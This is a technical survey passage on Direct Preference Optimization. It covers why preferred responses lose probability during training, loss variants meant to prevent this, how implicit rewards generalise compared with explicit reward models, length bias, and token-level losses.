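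In a 2024 paper on the learning dynamics of fine-tuning, Ren and Sutherland offer another explanation, the squeezing effect. Suppose a model gives four tokens probabilities of 80%, 10%, 9% and 1%. The second is the chosen token, the last is the rejected one, and a training step pushes down only the rejected token. The gradient raises each of the other logits in proportion to that token's probability, so the first token's logit rises most. With a step size of one on the logits, the first token rises from 80% to 89%, while the chosen token falls from 10% to 5.5%.

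Razin and colleagues reply that squeezing can't cause displacement in the setting where Ren and Sutherland analysed it, a linear model with one-token responses and fixed hidden embeddings. DPO pushes the chosen token up as well as the rejected token down, and the parts of these two updates that are proportional to each token's probability cancel. In the example, only the chosen and rejected logits change, and the chosen token rises from 10% to 23%. But the cancellation requires both tokens to follow the same context. In longer responses, the words after the first difference have different contexts, so squeezing may still contribute there. Razin and colleagues conclude only that squeezing does not fully explain displacement.

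A third account treats the fall as expected. Rafailov and colleagues attribute the decline in implicit rewards to the choice of reference model. The underlying mathematics is short. Averaged over responses drawn from the reference model, the log-ratio is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right] = -\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta\big) \le 0$$

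Developers often fine-tune a model on the chosen responses before running DPO, so those responses resemble samples from the reference model. Any change to the model must then lower their log-probability on average. For the same reason, if the model wrote both responses itself, as in the refusal experiment, the chosen responses can gain log-probability on average only if the rejected ones lose at least as much.

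Razin and colleagues object that displacement also occurs in models that didn't undergo the fine-tuning. Fine-tuning therefore isn't necessary for displacement, but the equation still holds wherever the chosen responses are typical of the reference model. However, the equation doesn't limit how far the probability of the chosen response can fall or identify which responses gain probability. It therefore can't distinguish a model that has moved from one good refusal to another from a model that has stopped refusing.

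Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, attribute part of the fall in the preferred response's probability to interactions between training pairs. After one training step on a single pair, the chosen response and a response similar in meaning became more likely, the rejected response became less likely, and unrelated responses hardly changed. After one step on a whole dataset, many chosen responses became less likely. Kim and colleagues prove that DPO makes a response more likely if it wins more often in the data than the model predicts, but the proof assumes that each response is updated separately. At the start of training, the model predicts a 50% chance for every comparison, so a response that always wins should become more likely. The falls must therefore come from the parameters that responses share.

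Differences in setup may explain why the single-pair result seems to contradict the single-prompt falls in Llama and OLMo. Kim and colleagues took one step, while Razin and colleagues recorded the lowest point of a longer run, and the sign of the change depends on the embeddings of the particular responses. Razin and colleagues also prove that additional pairs can worsen the fall even when their preferences are distinct. The explanations are therefore partly compatible, since similar representations can cause displacement within one pair and a large dataset can add to it.

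### When the fall is harmless

A fall in the preferred response's probability is harmless if that probability moves to responses that are at least as good. This is more likely when a question has many acceptable answers, and Razin and colleagues accept that such displacement may often be benign in general instruction following, where DPO has improved many models. Few responses to a mathematics problem are correct, so they argue that almost any displacement there is catastrophic. This may help explain why DPO made Llama worse at solving problems in an experiment by Yuan and colleagues, who did not test that cause.

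The length of training matters too, because a fall in probability that does no visible damage early on can continue as the model gets much worse. Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, trained Llama 3 8B Instruct to summarise Reddit posts. After one pass through the data, many chosen summaries had lost probability, yet a GPT-4 judge preferred the DPO model's summaries to the original model's 51.8% of the time. After four passes, the win rate was 34.7%. Of the chosen summaries that lost probability in the first pass, 99.63% lost more in each of the next three.

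### When one label decides correctness

Structured output is a harder case than summaries because it allows few acceptable alternatives. Fodeh and colleagues identify two problems with DPO on pairs of records that differ only in a label or a link. In gradient dilution, formatting tokens take up much of the update. In token erosion, the correct label loses probability even as the margin for the whole record grows, which is likelihood displacement at the level of one token.

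DPO's terms for the tokens before the first difference between the responses cancel, so dilution can come only from the tokens after it. Dilution should be weaker when the model already predicts the format with high probability. If 200 formatting tokens follow the label, each with probability 0.99, their gradients on the logits have a total size of about 4 in each response, compared with 2 for the label itself. At a probability of 0.999, the total is only 0.4. Some of this gradient also cancels between the two responses.

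Fodeh and colleagues' remedy, TAB-PO, adds a barrier to the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{TAB-PO}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} + \frac{\lambda}{|G|}\sum_{t \in G} -\log \pi_\theta(y_{w,t} \mid x, y_{w,<t}), \qquad G = \{\,t : \pi_\theta(y_{w,t} \mid x, y_{w,<t}) < \tau\,\}$$

The set G contains the tokens in the chosen response whose current probability is below a threshold τ. The barrier raises the probability of only those tokens, and it adds nothing if G is empty. It can be applied without identifying the label tokens, because the model usually assigns high probability to formatting tokens and lower probability to label tokens.

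The researchers tested six models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters on two tasks. In PV-Miner, a model marks passages of clinical communication with a code and a more specific sub-code. The table gives F1 scores for the sub-codes, averaged over three runs. F1 combines the share of predicted labels that are correct with the share of correct labels that the model finds.

| Model | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | DPO-Positive | TAB-PO |
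|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 66.9 | 65.4 | 66.7 | 74.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 69.6 | 70.7 | 71.1 | 78.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 73.5 | 71.6 | 72.0 | 78.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.5 | 75.8 | 75.6 | 80.6 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 71.1 | 74.9 | 74.9 | 79.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80.1 | 79.8 | 80.6 | 82.7 |

DPO made three of the six models worse than supervised fine-tuning alone, and TAB-PO improved all of them by an average of 6.25 points. On SciERC, which tests extraction from scientific text, TAB-PO gained an average of 7.9 points on identifying relations between entities and 10.1 on linking mentions of the same entity. It gained only 1.2 points on identifying each entity's type, where the fine-tuned models had less room to improve.

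The gains are large and consistent, but they don't show that better use of preferences caused them. The barrier is supervised training on the correct answer, concentrated on the tokens that are hard for the model, and weakening it reduced performance. Training with the barrier alone, without rejected records, would separate its effect from that of the preferences. Fodeh and colleagues' measurements support dilution, because a visible part of the gradient in DPO and its variants went to formatting, and TAB-PO shifted more of it to the decisive tokens. The evidence for erosion is less direct, since they plot the margin and the barrier's activity instead of the probability of correct labels under plain DPO.

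### How the remedies differ

Other remedies change the loss for the whole response. One way to compare them is with the opening example, in which the log-probability of the chosen response fell by 10 nats and that of the rejected response fell by 40. A loss that rules out this outcome should be higher after these drops than before them.

| Loss | Change from DPO | At the start | After both fall |
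|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | none | 0.69 | 0.05 |
| Added likelihood term | adds −log π(y_w), with weight 1 | 100.7 | 110.0 |
| DPO-Positive | subtracts a penalty from the margin if the chosen response falls below its reference probability (weight 5) | 0.69 | 2.13 |
| DPO-Shift | multiplies the rejected response's reward by 0.95 | 0.69 | 0.06 |
| Bounded-DPO | mixes the rejected response's probability half and half with the reference model's | 0.69 | 1.26 |
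| SquaredPO | replaces the KL penalty with a nonconvex one | 0.69 | 0.00 |

The added likelihood term is the bluntest of these. Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) point out in *Rethinking DPO* that it adds a constant to the coefficient on the chosen response's gradient, while DPO's share shrinks as the margin grows. With a weight of 1 and β at 0.1, the likelihood term is 20 times as strong as DPO's at the first step. In a small test, they trained a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model for 100 passes on 1% of UltraFeedback. The likelihood term drove the chosen responses' probability towards 100% and moved the model far from its reference. Training for so many passes exaggerates the problem, but the weight clearly matters.

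DPO-Positive, from Pal and colleagues' *Smaug* paper, acts only when the chosen response's probability falls below its value under the reference model. Cho and colleagues object that the loss can still reach its minimum by driving the rejected response's probability to zero, without raising that of the chosen one. This happened in a toy problem with four possible responses per prompt. In their test with Qwen, however, DPO-Positive raised the chosen responses' probability and kept the trained model close to the reference model.

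Their method, Bounded-DPO, limits how much the rejected response can lower the loss. With an even mixture, the rejected response's probability in the formula can never fall below half its reference value, so it can add at most β log 2, or 0.07, to the margin. Any further increase must come from the chosen response. If training lowers the loss on a single pair at every step, the chosen response keeps at least half its original probability. This guarantee does not hold when many pairs are trained together, because the average loss can fall while one pair's loss rises.

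IFEval tests whether models follow instructions that a program can check. With the 0.5B Qwen model, Bounded-DPO scored 27.2, compared with 25.3 for DPO, 26.0 for the added likelihood term and 26.5 for DPO-Positive. With the 7B model, Bounded-DPO scored 74.3, DPO 72.7, the added likelihood term 73.5 and DPO-Positive 72.5. Cho and colleagues ran each configuration once, so differences of about a point may be noise.

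*DPO-Shift* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) shrinks the rejected response's reward by a constant factor, much like the multiplier that Hejna and colleagues used to keep their robots' behavior close to the data. The paper shows that, after one training step, this raises the chosen response's probability relative to DPO whenever the gradients of the two responses point in similar directions, as they did for 71.4% of test pairs from UltraFeedback. The method usually also reduces the reward margin. The table shows that with a factor of 0.95, the loss can still fall when both probabilities fall, so it discourages displacement without preventing it.

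Yang and colleagues' results also show that undoing most of the displacement did not reliably improve the answers, so the chosen response's probability may be a poor measure of quality. With a factor of 0.95, perplexity on held-out chosen responses was 4.5, compared with 19.0 for DPO, a gap of about 1.4 nats per token. (Perplexity is lower when a model assigns a text higher probability.) Yet on MT-Bench, a set of 80 conversations that a language model grades from 1 to 10, the same setting scored 6.44 with Llama 3 8B, against 6.51 for DPO, and tied with DPO at 6.88 with Qwen 2 7B. Of the 16 settings they tried, seven beat DPO on Llama and three on Qwen.

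Pipano and colleagues start from the penalty in the derivation of DPO, the KL divergence, which is one of a family of penalties that are each defined by a function f of the ratio between the trained and reference probabilities. The DPO loss depends only on the responses in the data, so it also solves a problem whose penalty covers only those responses. If some response outside the data has at least as high a reward, the solution to that problem gives every response in the data at most c times its reference probability, where c ≤ 1 is the ratio at which f is smallest. For the KL divergence, c is 1/e, or about 37%. They therefore require f to have its minimum at 1 or above, which they prove is necessary to resist displacement, but not that it is sufficient.

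The SquaredPO loss uses f(t) = (log t)²/2, which makes the implicit reward β(log t)/t. This reward changes very quickly as a probability falls. With β at 0.1, the rejected response has to drop by only 3 nats to produce a margin of 6, whereas DPO would need a drop of 60. The pair then has almost no further influence on training, which helps explain why probabilities move less even though the loss in the table does not penalise both probabilities falling together. The reward also peaks when a response becomes e times as probable as before, so raising the chosen response's probability beyond that does not reduce the loss.

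The experimental results are consistent with SquaredPO keeping the model near its starting point. Chosen summaries still lost probability, but much less than under DPO, and only 4.21% of those that fell in the first pass kept falling throughout. SquaredPO avoided DPO's collapse but barely improved on the original model, with a win rate against it of 50.8% after one pass and 51.0% after four. Pipano and colleagues used settings that suit DPO, so tuning them for SquaredPO might produce larger gains.

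Filtering removes the problematic pairs without changing the loss. It had the best results in the refusal experiment, where the discarded pairs mostly compared two acceptable refusals and provided little information about refusing. It works poorly when the small differences are what the model needs to learn. A model can't learn to prefer 1932 to 1923 from a dataset without such pairs, and Fodeh and colleagues deliberately built near-identical records for TAB-PO. Their gains suggest that close pairs can be useful when the loss also protects the tokens that make the chosen response correct.

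## Surface wording, length and meaning: what the implicit reward generalises from

A model can learn to rank its training pairs correctly without learning why people preferred the chosen responses. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, trained two kinds of reward model on 2,000 UltraFeedback pairs until both ranked more than 99% of them correctly. On new pairs from the same dataset, the explicit kind was right 75% of the time, and the implicit kind, which DPO trains, only 65%. Both kinds used the same initial language models, data and loss, and differed only in how they compute a response's reward.

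### How one training step changes an unseen response

An explicit reward model reads the prompt x and the whole response y. Its reward is ⟨u, h(x, y)⟩, the inner product of a learned vector u, called a linear head, and the network's final hidden embedding h(x, y). The implicit reward comes from the probabilities of the response's tokens instead.

To compare the two, Razin and colleagues calculate how one training step on a pair changes the reward of some other response ȳ to a prompt x̄. They hold the hidden embeddings fixed, so that training adjusts only the linear head or the unembeddings. For the explicit model, the change is

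$$\Delta r(\bar x, \bar y) = \eta\, g\, \big\langle h(\bar x, \bar y),\; h(x, y_w) - h(x, y_l) \big\rangle$$

where η is the learning rate and g is a positive factor that shrinks as the pair's margin grows. The reward of ȳ rises if its embedding is more closely aligned with that of the chosen response than with that of the rejected one. The words in ȳ matter only through this embedding, and texts with similar meanings tend to have similar embeddings.

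For the implicit reward, the change involves every position k in ȳ and every position l in the two training responses:

$$\Delta r(\bar x, \bar y) \approx \eta\, g\, \beta^2 \Big[ \sum_{k,l} \rho_{k,l}(y_w)\, \langle \bar h_k, h_{w,l} \rangle - \sum_{k,l} \rho_{k,l}(y_l)\, \langle \bar h_k, h_{l,l} \rangle \Big]$$

Here each h is the hidden embedding at one position, as in the CHES score. The coefficient ρ depends on the tokens themselves. For a training response v, it is

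$$\rho_{k,l}(v) = \mathbb{1}[\bar y_k = v_l] - \pi(\bar y_k \mid x, v_{<l}) - \pi(v_l \mid \bar x, \bar y_{<k}) + \sum_z \pi(z \mid \bar x, \bar y_{<k})\, \pi(z \mid x, v_{<l})$$

When the two tokens match, ρ is positive, and a similar context raises the reward of ȳ, as it would in the explicit model. When they differ, ρ can be negative, especially if each token would have been likely in the other's place, as synonyms often are. A paraphrase of a chosen response can therefore lose reward.

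Suppose a model answers a question with "yes" 40% of the time, "certainly" 30%, "no" 20% and "nope" 10%, and a training pair prefers "yes" to "no". A small training step raises the logit of "yes" by d and lowers that of "no" by d. Because the probabilities must still sum to one, the log-probability of every word also falls by 0.4d − 0.2d, or 0.2d. The log-probability of "yes" therefore rises by 0.8d overall, while that of "certainly" falls by 0.2d, although the two words mean the same. "Nope" also falls by 0.2d, so the change in implicit reward doesn't indicate which of the two unseen answers is better. An explicit reward model would score "certainly" above "nope" if the embedding of "certainly" lay on the same side as that of "yes".

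### The theorem on unseen tokens

Razin and colleagues prove a general version of this example. They assume that the hidden embeddings stay fixed, every training response is a single token, both kinds of model can rank all the training pairs correctly, and the learning rate is small enough. The test pairs consist of single tokens that never appear as responses in the training data.

Under these conditions, both models reach zero training loss and perfect training accuracy in the limit. The implicit model's accuracy on the test pairs is exactly 50% throughout training. The explicit model eventually ranks correctly every test pair that the max-margin separator does. This separator is the shortest vector u for which each chosen training response scores at least one unit higher than the rejected response in its pair.

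The negative result holds because the gradient is zero for the unembedding of any token that is not a training response, so the gap between the logits of two such tokens never changes. Their implicit rewards are therefore always equal, and a tie counts as half right. The positive result depends on the embeddings arranging responses by the quality that the labels reflect. If they don't, the explicit model may do no better than guessing.

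The theorem depends heavily on the assumption that embeddings are fixed. In ordinary training the embeddings change, which can separate the logits of two unseen tokens, and real test responses share most of their vocabulary with the training data. The theorem identifies a weakness but doesn't establish how large it is in practice.

### Agreeing in other words

To measure this, Razin and colleagues trained four small models on pairs of responses to statements, updating all the models' parameters. The chosen responses agreed with the statement in one of four fixed wordings, such as "A truthful reply is yes", and the rejected ones disagreed in one of four others, such as "My judgement: no". Both kinds of reward model ranked every pair correctly, even for statements that were not in the training data.

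The test then replaced the wordings with others, such as "My response would be certainly" and "I lean toward nope". The explicit models still ranked every pair correctly. The implicit models ranked 2.2% of pairs correctly when the statements came from training and 1.9% when the statements were new.

A score of 2% is far below the 50% in the theorem, so the implicit models had learned something that made them favour the wrong responses. The choice of paraphrases may explain part of this. Two of the four rejected wordings in training begin with "My", and so do both of the new agreeing responses. The new disagreeing responses begin with "I", which opens none of the training responses. Training that makes "My" a less likely opening would therefore penalise the agreeing responses, which should win. This would still be reliance on a surface cue, and the same words did not mislead the explicit models.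 But with different paraphrases, the implicit models might have scored closer to chance.

### Paraphrase, translation and new subjects

The larger experiment used six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. GPT-4.1 paraphrased the UltraFeedback test responses or translated them into French or Spanish. The other test sets contain mathematics and code, and some come from *RewardBench* (2024), a collection of pairs for testing reward models. The table shows average accuracy after training on UltraFeedback.

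| Test pairs | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, original wording | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback, paraphrased | 68.7% | 57.9% |
| UltraFeedback, in French | 64.5% | 61.6% |
| UltraFeedback, in Spanish | 66.2% | 61.2% |
| RewardBench, mathematics | 51.3% | 73.7% |
| RewardMATH | 59.4% | 59.3% |
| RewardBench, code | 75.4% | 83.0% |

Razin and colleagues conclude that implicit rewards are less robust to changes in wording. The explicit models were more accurate on every version of UltraFeedback, but they were already 10.6 points ahead on the original wording. Paraphrasing lowered the accuracy of both kinds of model by between six and seven points. Translation lowered it by 9 to 11 points for the explicit models and only about 3 for the implicit ones, perhaps because the implicit ones had less accuracy to lose. The researchers explain the initial gap by saying that even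 new responses in the same dataset involve a change of wording, since they resemble the training responses in meaning but use different words. This is plausible, but the chat results don't test it separately.

After training on 1,000 pairs of mathematics solutions, both kinds of model scored 97% on new pairs from the same dataset. On RewardBench's mathematics pairs, which the researchers count as a change of wording, the explicit models scored 98.8% and the implicit ones 51.5%. Such small models are unlikely to have learned to check mathematics almost perfectly from 1,000 pairs. The explicit models' score might instead come from a difference in style between right and wrong solutions that is common to both datasets. If so, the explicit models carried over a stylistic cue that the implicit ones could not, and the result doesn't show that they recognised correct solutions.

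When the subject changed from chat to mathematics or code, the implicit reward models did as well as the explicit ones or better, leading by 22 points on one set. Razin and colleagues leave the reason open. The claim that implicit rewards generalise worse therefore doesn't hold in these cases.

The researchers also ruled out two design differences as causes of the gap. It remained when they trained explicit models on the embeddings at every token instead of only the last, and when they removed the reference model from the implicit reward.

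### Is generating harder than verifying?

Another explanation for the gap is that a model trained with DPO must both judge answers and write them. To give correct answers a high reward, it must make them more probable, and writing a correct answer is often harder than recognising one.

Razin and colleagues show that a model can learn to rank correct answers above incorrect ones without becoming likely to generate them. The implicit reward measures change in probability from the reference model, so correct answers can have the highest rewards and remain extremely rare. They prove that the rewards of all correct answers can exceed those of all incorrect answers by a margin of δ while the total probability of correct answers grows by a factor of at most e^{δ/β}. With δ and β both at 0.1, that factor is about 2.7. A model that initially wrote a correct answer once in a trillion attempts could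 therefore rank every pair correctly and still write correct answers fewer than three times in a trillion.

Their test used Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Checking a proposed route is easy, but no known method finds one quickly in every large network. They trained Pythia 1B on 1,000 random networks of ten points, with a valid route as the chosen response and an invalid one as the rejected response. On 200 new networks, the implicit model picked the valid route 99.3% of the time and the explicit model 98.0%. When asked to write a route itself, the implicit model produced no valid routes for any network in the training or test set.

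This refutes the claim that an implicit reward must learn to generate before it can verify. Razin and colleagues acknowledge that it does not settle whether difficulty in generation explains why DPO sometimes produces worse text than reinforcement learning with an explicit reward model.

### Other comparisons of the two rewards

*On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024) gave earlier evidence for a gap. Lin, Seto and colleagues trained Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B and Mistral 7B on one of three preference datasets and tested them on that dataset and five others. The explicit model beat the implicit one in 52% of comparisons on held-out pairs from the training dataset, and in more than 90% on the other datasets. The implicit model's accuracy was 3% lower on average and 7% lower at most.

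They then changed one thing at a time. In one test, the prompts came from UltraFeedback but Llama 3 8B wrote the responses. In another, models trained on summaries of Reddit posts judged summaries of news articles. The implicit reward did worse in both tests.

On familiar data, Lin and colleagues found no gap, while Razin and colleagues found a large one. Razin and colleagues made five passes through only 2,000 training pairs, which may have encouraged memorisation. The results on unfamiliar data are easier to reconcile, because Lin and colleagues' 2024 study used conversation, answers to questions and summaries, while the implicit models' successes in Razin and colleagues' 2025 study were in mathematics and code.

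A gap of 3% can matter when developers use the reward to label new training pairs. Lin and colleagues generated new responses with Gemma 2B, used a reward model to pick the best and worst, and ran DPO again. After two rounds, the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 10.1% to 13.9% with the explicit reward and to 11.1% with the implicit one.

Benchmark results conflict on whether implicit or explicit rewards are more accurate. On *RMGAP* (2026), which tests reward models on diverse preferences, the implicit reward of a Tulu 3 model with 8 billion parameters scored 55.4, while several explicit models scored between 62 and 70. Those models had different training data, so the gap is weak evidence about the form of the reward. *RM-Bench* (2024) compared Tulu 2.5 models trained on the same preference data and found the implicit rewards of DPO models more accurate than explicit reward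 models, which scored only 52% to 60%.

### Length as a surface cue

Length is a simpler cue than wording, and the preferred responses in preference data are often longer. In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024) found that chosen responses in HH-RLHF averaged 79.6 tokens and rejected ones 75.7. For summaries of Reddit posts, the averages were 37.9 and 35.2. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) found the same tendency in comparisons of clinical answers, where the preferred answers were longer even when they were no safer.

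Although these differences are small, after DPO on either dataset Pythia 2.8B wrote answers about twice as long as those in the data. On HH-RLHF, this happened within the first tenth of a pass through the data, which was also when the win rate peaked. Park and colleagues suggest that the model quickly exploited length and then failed to learn harder features of the preferences.

The form of the loss may add to the length bias in the data. If training raises the log-ratio of every token by 0.01, a chosen response of 200 tokens gains 2 nats and a rejected one of 100 tokens gains 1, so with β at 0.1 the margin grows by 0.1. If every log-ratio falls by 0.01, the margin shrinks by the same amount. Summing over tokens therefore lets a difference in length change the margin in either direction. *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence*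 (2024) calls this a drawback unique to DPO, because an explicit reward model outputs one number however long the response is. Such a model can still learn length bias from the data. The paper's remedy, SamPO, uses the same number of token log-ratios from the chosen and rejected responses.

Park and colleagues also found that the implicit reward had little or no correlation with length on responses from the dataset, but on the trained model's own answers, length explained 30% to 46% of the variation in reward. A developer who checked only the preference pairs would have missed the link with length.

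Some of that correlation arises because the implicit reward is a sum over tokens. A model tends to write tokens that training has made more likely, so the log-ratio of each token in its own answers is positive on average. Longer answers therefore get higher rewards, even if the model has no bias towards length. The doubling of answer length is better evidence of a bias. But the effect of summing is still a problem whenever researchers use the implicit reward to rank a model's own answers. In *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024), the preferred answers were on average 1,031 characters longer than the rejected ones until the researchers added a length penalty.

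### What length normalisation changes

When Meng and colleagues removed SimPO's division by length, the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 fell from 21.5% to 11.9% for the base version of Mistral 7B and from 32.1% to 19.1% for the instruction-tuned version, below DPO in both cases. The models wrote long, repetitive text. In pairs where the chosen response was shorter than the rejected one, the margin stayed negative.

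This result applies to SimPO more than to DPO. Without a reference model, a response of 200 tokens might start 100 nats behind one of 100 tokens, and training has to overcome that gap. DPO removes the initial gap by subtracting the reference model's log-probability. On held-out responses, the correlation between length and average log-probability was 0.82 for SimPO without the division by length, 0.59 for DPO and 0.34 for full SimPO. Yet DPO's answers were no longer than SimPO's, and the DPO and SimPO versions of Llama 3 8B Instruct both wrote slightly shorter answers than the original model. The size of the effect on SimPO is uncertain, since *Intrinsic Mutual Information as a Modulator for Preference Optimization* (2026) reports 30.5% for the instruction-tuned Mistral without the division.

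Length-normalised DPO keeps the reference model and averages the token log-ratios, which means dividing their sum by the length of the response:

$$\hat r(y) = \frac{\beta}{|y|}\,\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

*Limite 1B* uses this length-normalised form with β at 5, as do most of the runs in *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025), a study of preference datasets. This is the same as ordinary DPO with β at 0.1 when both responses are 50 tokens long, and with β at 0.01 when both are 500 tokens long. The lower value lets the model move much further from the reference. Comparisons that add division by length without adjusting β therefore also change the effective β. *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (2026) found that normalisation hurt its method on two of its benchmarks, and notes that normalisation effectively lowers β. *Uncertainty-Normalized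 Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) compensates by multiplying β by a typical response length from the training data.

Length normalisation makes the loss less sensitive to fine differences between long responses. With β at 5, a wrong year has a weight of 0.1 in a response of 50 tokens but only 0.01 in one of 500, although the error is equally serious. The terms for a shared opening also stop cancelling when the lengths differ. If a chosen response of 200 tokens and a rejected one of 100 begin with the same 50 tokens, each of those tokens has a weight of 0.025 in the chosen response and 0.05 in the rejected one. Training then lowers the probability of the shared opening, whereas it raises that probability if the chosen response is the shorter one.

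### Separating length from quality

Park and colleagues instead subtract a penalty of α per token from the reward in DPO's original objective. The resulting loss, R-DPO, is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{R-DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(m + \alpha\,(|y_w| - |y_l|)\big)$$

With α at 0.01, a chosen response that is 50 tokens longer than the rejected one starts with a value of 0.5 in the logistic function, as if part of the label were already accounted for by length. At the first step, the pair's gradient factor is about 24% smaller than under DPO, or 24% larger if the chosen response is 50 tokens shorter. Among models that wrote answers of similar length, those trained with the penalty had win rates up to 20% higher on HH-RLHF and 15% higher on summaries.

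Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, replace the fixed penalty with a learned one. Their loss adds a bias parameter θ to the margin when only the chosen response is long, and subtracts it when only the rejected one is. A version for named annotators gives each one a separate θ. They tested it on MultiPref, a dataset of 30,847 judgements by 227 people, and counted a response as long if it had at least 1.5 times as many words as the other response.

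They measured answer length and how much better the implicit reward predicts labels on held-out pairs that differ in length than on pairs that don't. A large positive gap suggests that the model relies on length, while a negative gap suggests that it has learned to prefer short answers.

| Method | Tokens, Qwen 2.5 0.5B | Gap | Tokens, Llama 3.1 8B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 289 | – | 310 | – |
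| DPO | 385 | 0.13 | 378 | 0.09 |
| SamPO | 421 | 0.09 | 383 | 0.06 |
| R-DPO | 311 | −0.04 | 317 | −0.04 |
| BA-DPO, one shared θ | 341 | 0.02 | 344 | 0.03 |

DPO lengthened answers by 96 and 68 tokens, much less than the doubling in 2024. R-DPO removed most of the increase but overshot. The researchers had already cut its α to a quarter of the published value because, at that value, the smaller model's answers fell to 138 tokens and used more Markdown than DPO's. The gap is an imperfect measure, since pairs that differ in length may be easier or harder to judge.

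The same annotators favoured Markdown about as strongly as length, yet DPO barely changed how often the models used Markdown. So the bias in the labels doesn't by itself determine which cue a model learns. Summing over tokens could explain why length had more effect than Markdown, but SamPO removes the imbalance that summing creates, and its answers were even longer than DPO's. Length-normalised DPO would be another test of this explanation, but the comparison doesn't include it.

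Ferrara and colleagues also prove that labels cannot show how much of annotators' shared preference for long responses reflects quality. If every annotator added one point to long responses out of habit, the votes would be the same as if long responses were truly one point better and no annotator were biased. Labels can still show that one annotator favours length more than another. To illustrate the consequence, the researchers added signatures to responses and simulated annotators who tended to favour women's names. DPO raised the smaller model's probability of signing with a woman's name from 50% to 96%, while with BA-DPO using one θ per attribute it was 55%.

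BA-DPO could do this only because the researchers specified which attribute to discount and because training started from a model that used both groups of names equally. Length has no such natural target, because a longer answer is sometimes better. Ferrara and colleagues suggest estimating the shared bias from a small set of judgements by annotators known to be unbiased.

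## Losses that weight tokens or compare them separately

Length normalisation shrinks the weight of every token in a long response by the same factor, including tokens that state a wrong year. Other losses can treat each token differently. Some keep DPO's comparison of whole responses but multiply each token's log-ratio by a weight. Others rewrite the Bradley-Terry model in terms of individual token choices, which adds terms to the loss or replaces the single comparison with one at every position.

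### A weight for each token

Let ℓ_t(y) be the log-ratio of token t in response y. The general weighted loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\Big(\beta \sum_{t} a_t\, \ell_t(y_w) \;-\; \beta \sum_{t} b_t\, \ell_t(y_l)\Big)$$

where a_t and b_t are the weights of the tokens in the chosen and rejected responses. DPO sets every weight to one, and its length-normalised version sets each weight to one over the length of the response. The gradient at each token is proportional to its weight.

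Each response in the Sydney Harbour Bridge pair has 13 tokens. If the year gets a weight of 13 and every other token gets zero, the average weight stays at one. The odds of 1932 against 1923 then need to grow by a factor of only 4.7 for the year alone to produce a margin of two, compared with nearly 500 million under plain DPO. The words after the year no longer contribute to the loss, so training doesn't directly penalise "carries road and rail traffic" for following the wrong date.

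If the weight of 13 falls on "carries" instead, the model can reach the same margin by cutting the probability of that word after "1923" from 55% to 12%, while writing the wrong year as often as before. If the weight falls on "opened", which comes before the year, the two terms cancel and the model learns nothing from the pair.

Badly placed weights can also do more harm than equal weights, because a shared word may get different weights in the two responses. If "opened" has a weight of two in the chosen response and one in the rejected response, its terms no longer cancel. The loss then falls whenever "opened" becomes more likely, whichever year follows it.

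### The extra term in TDPO

The original derivation of DPO has one normalising constant, Z(x), which depends only on the prompt and so cancels between the two responses. Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Token-level Direct Preference Optimization*, derive a loss called TDPO from the choice of each token. They look for the best way to choose the next token if the reference model writes the rest. For the text so far, s, and a next token z, the solution π* satisfies

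$$Q_{\text{ref}}(s,z) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(z \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(z \mid s)} + \beta \log Z(s)$$

Here Q_ref is the expected reward if the model writes z and the reference model then finishes the response. The constant now depends on everything written so far. In the bridge pair, the constant is the same for both responses up to the year. After that, one text contains 1932 and the other 1923, so the constants differ, and subtracting one response's total from the other's no longer removes them.

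Zeng and colleagues remove the constant within each response instead. The advantage of a token is Q_ref minus the average of Q_ref over the tokens that the reference model might write next. Both quantities contain β log Z(s), so it cancels. The average also contains the mean of log(π*/π_ref) under the reference model, which is a negative KL divergence, and this leaves

$$A_{\text{ref}}(s,z) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(z \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(z \mid s)} + \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid s) \,\|\, \pi^*(\cdot \mid s)\big)$$

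Adding up the advantages in each response gives the first version of the loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{TDPO}_1} = -\log \sigma\big(m + \beta K(y_w) - \beta K(y_l)\big), \qquad K(y) = \sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\|\, \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)$$

Rafailov and colleagues' token-level derivation has no such term because they define the value of an unfinished text as β log Z(s). The two derivations therefore have different target policies. TDPO's is a one-step improvement on the reference model, while DPO's accounts for the improved model also writing the later tokens.

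The KL divergence that TDPO uses at each position depends only on the words before it. In the bridge pair, it is the same for both responses up to and including the position of the year, so it cancels where the error is. Every log-ratio also keeps a weight of one. TDPO therefore changes how training controls drift from the reference model but gives the decisive token no extra weight.

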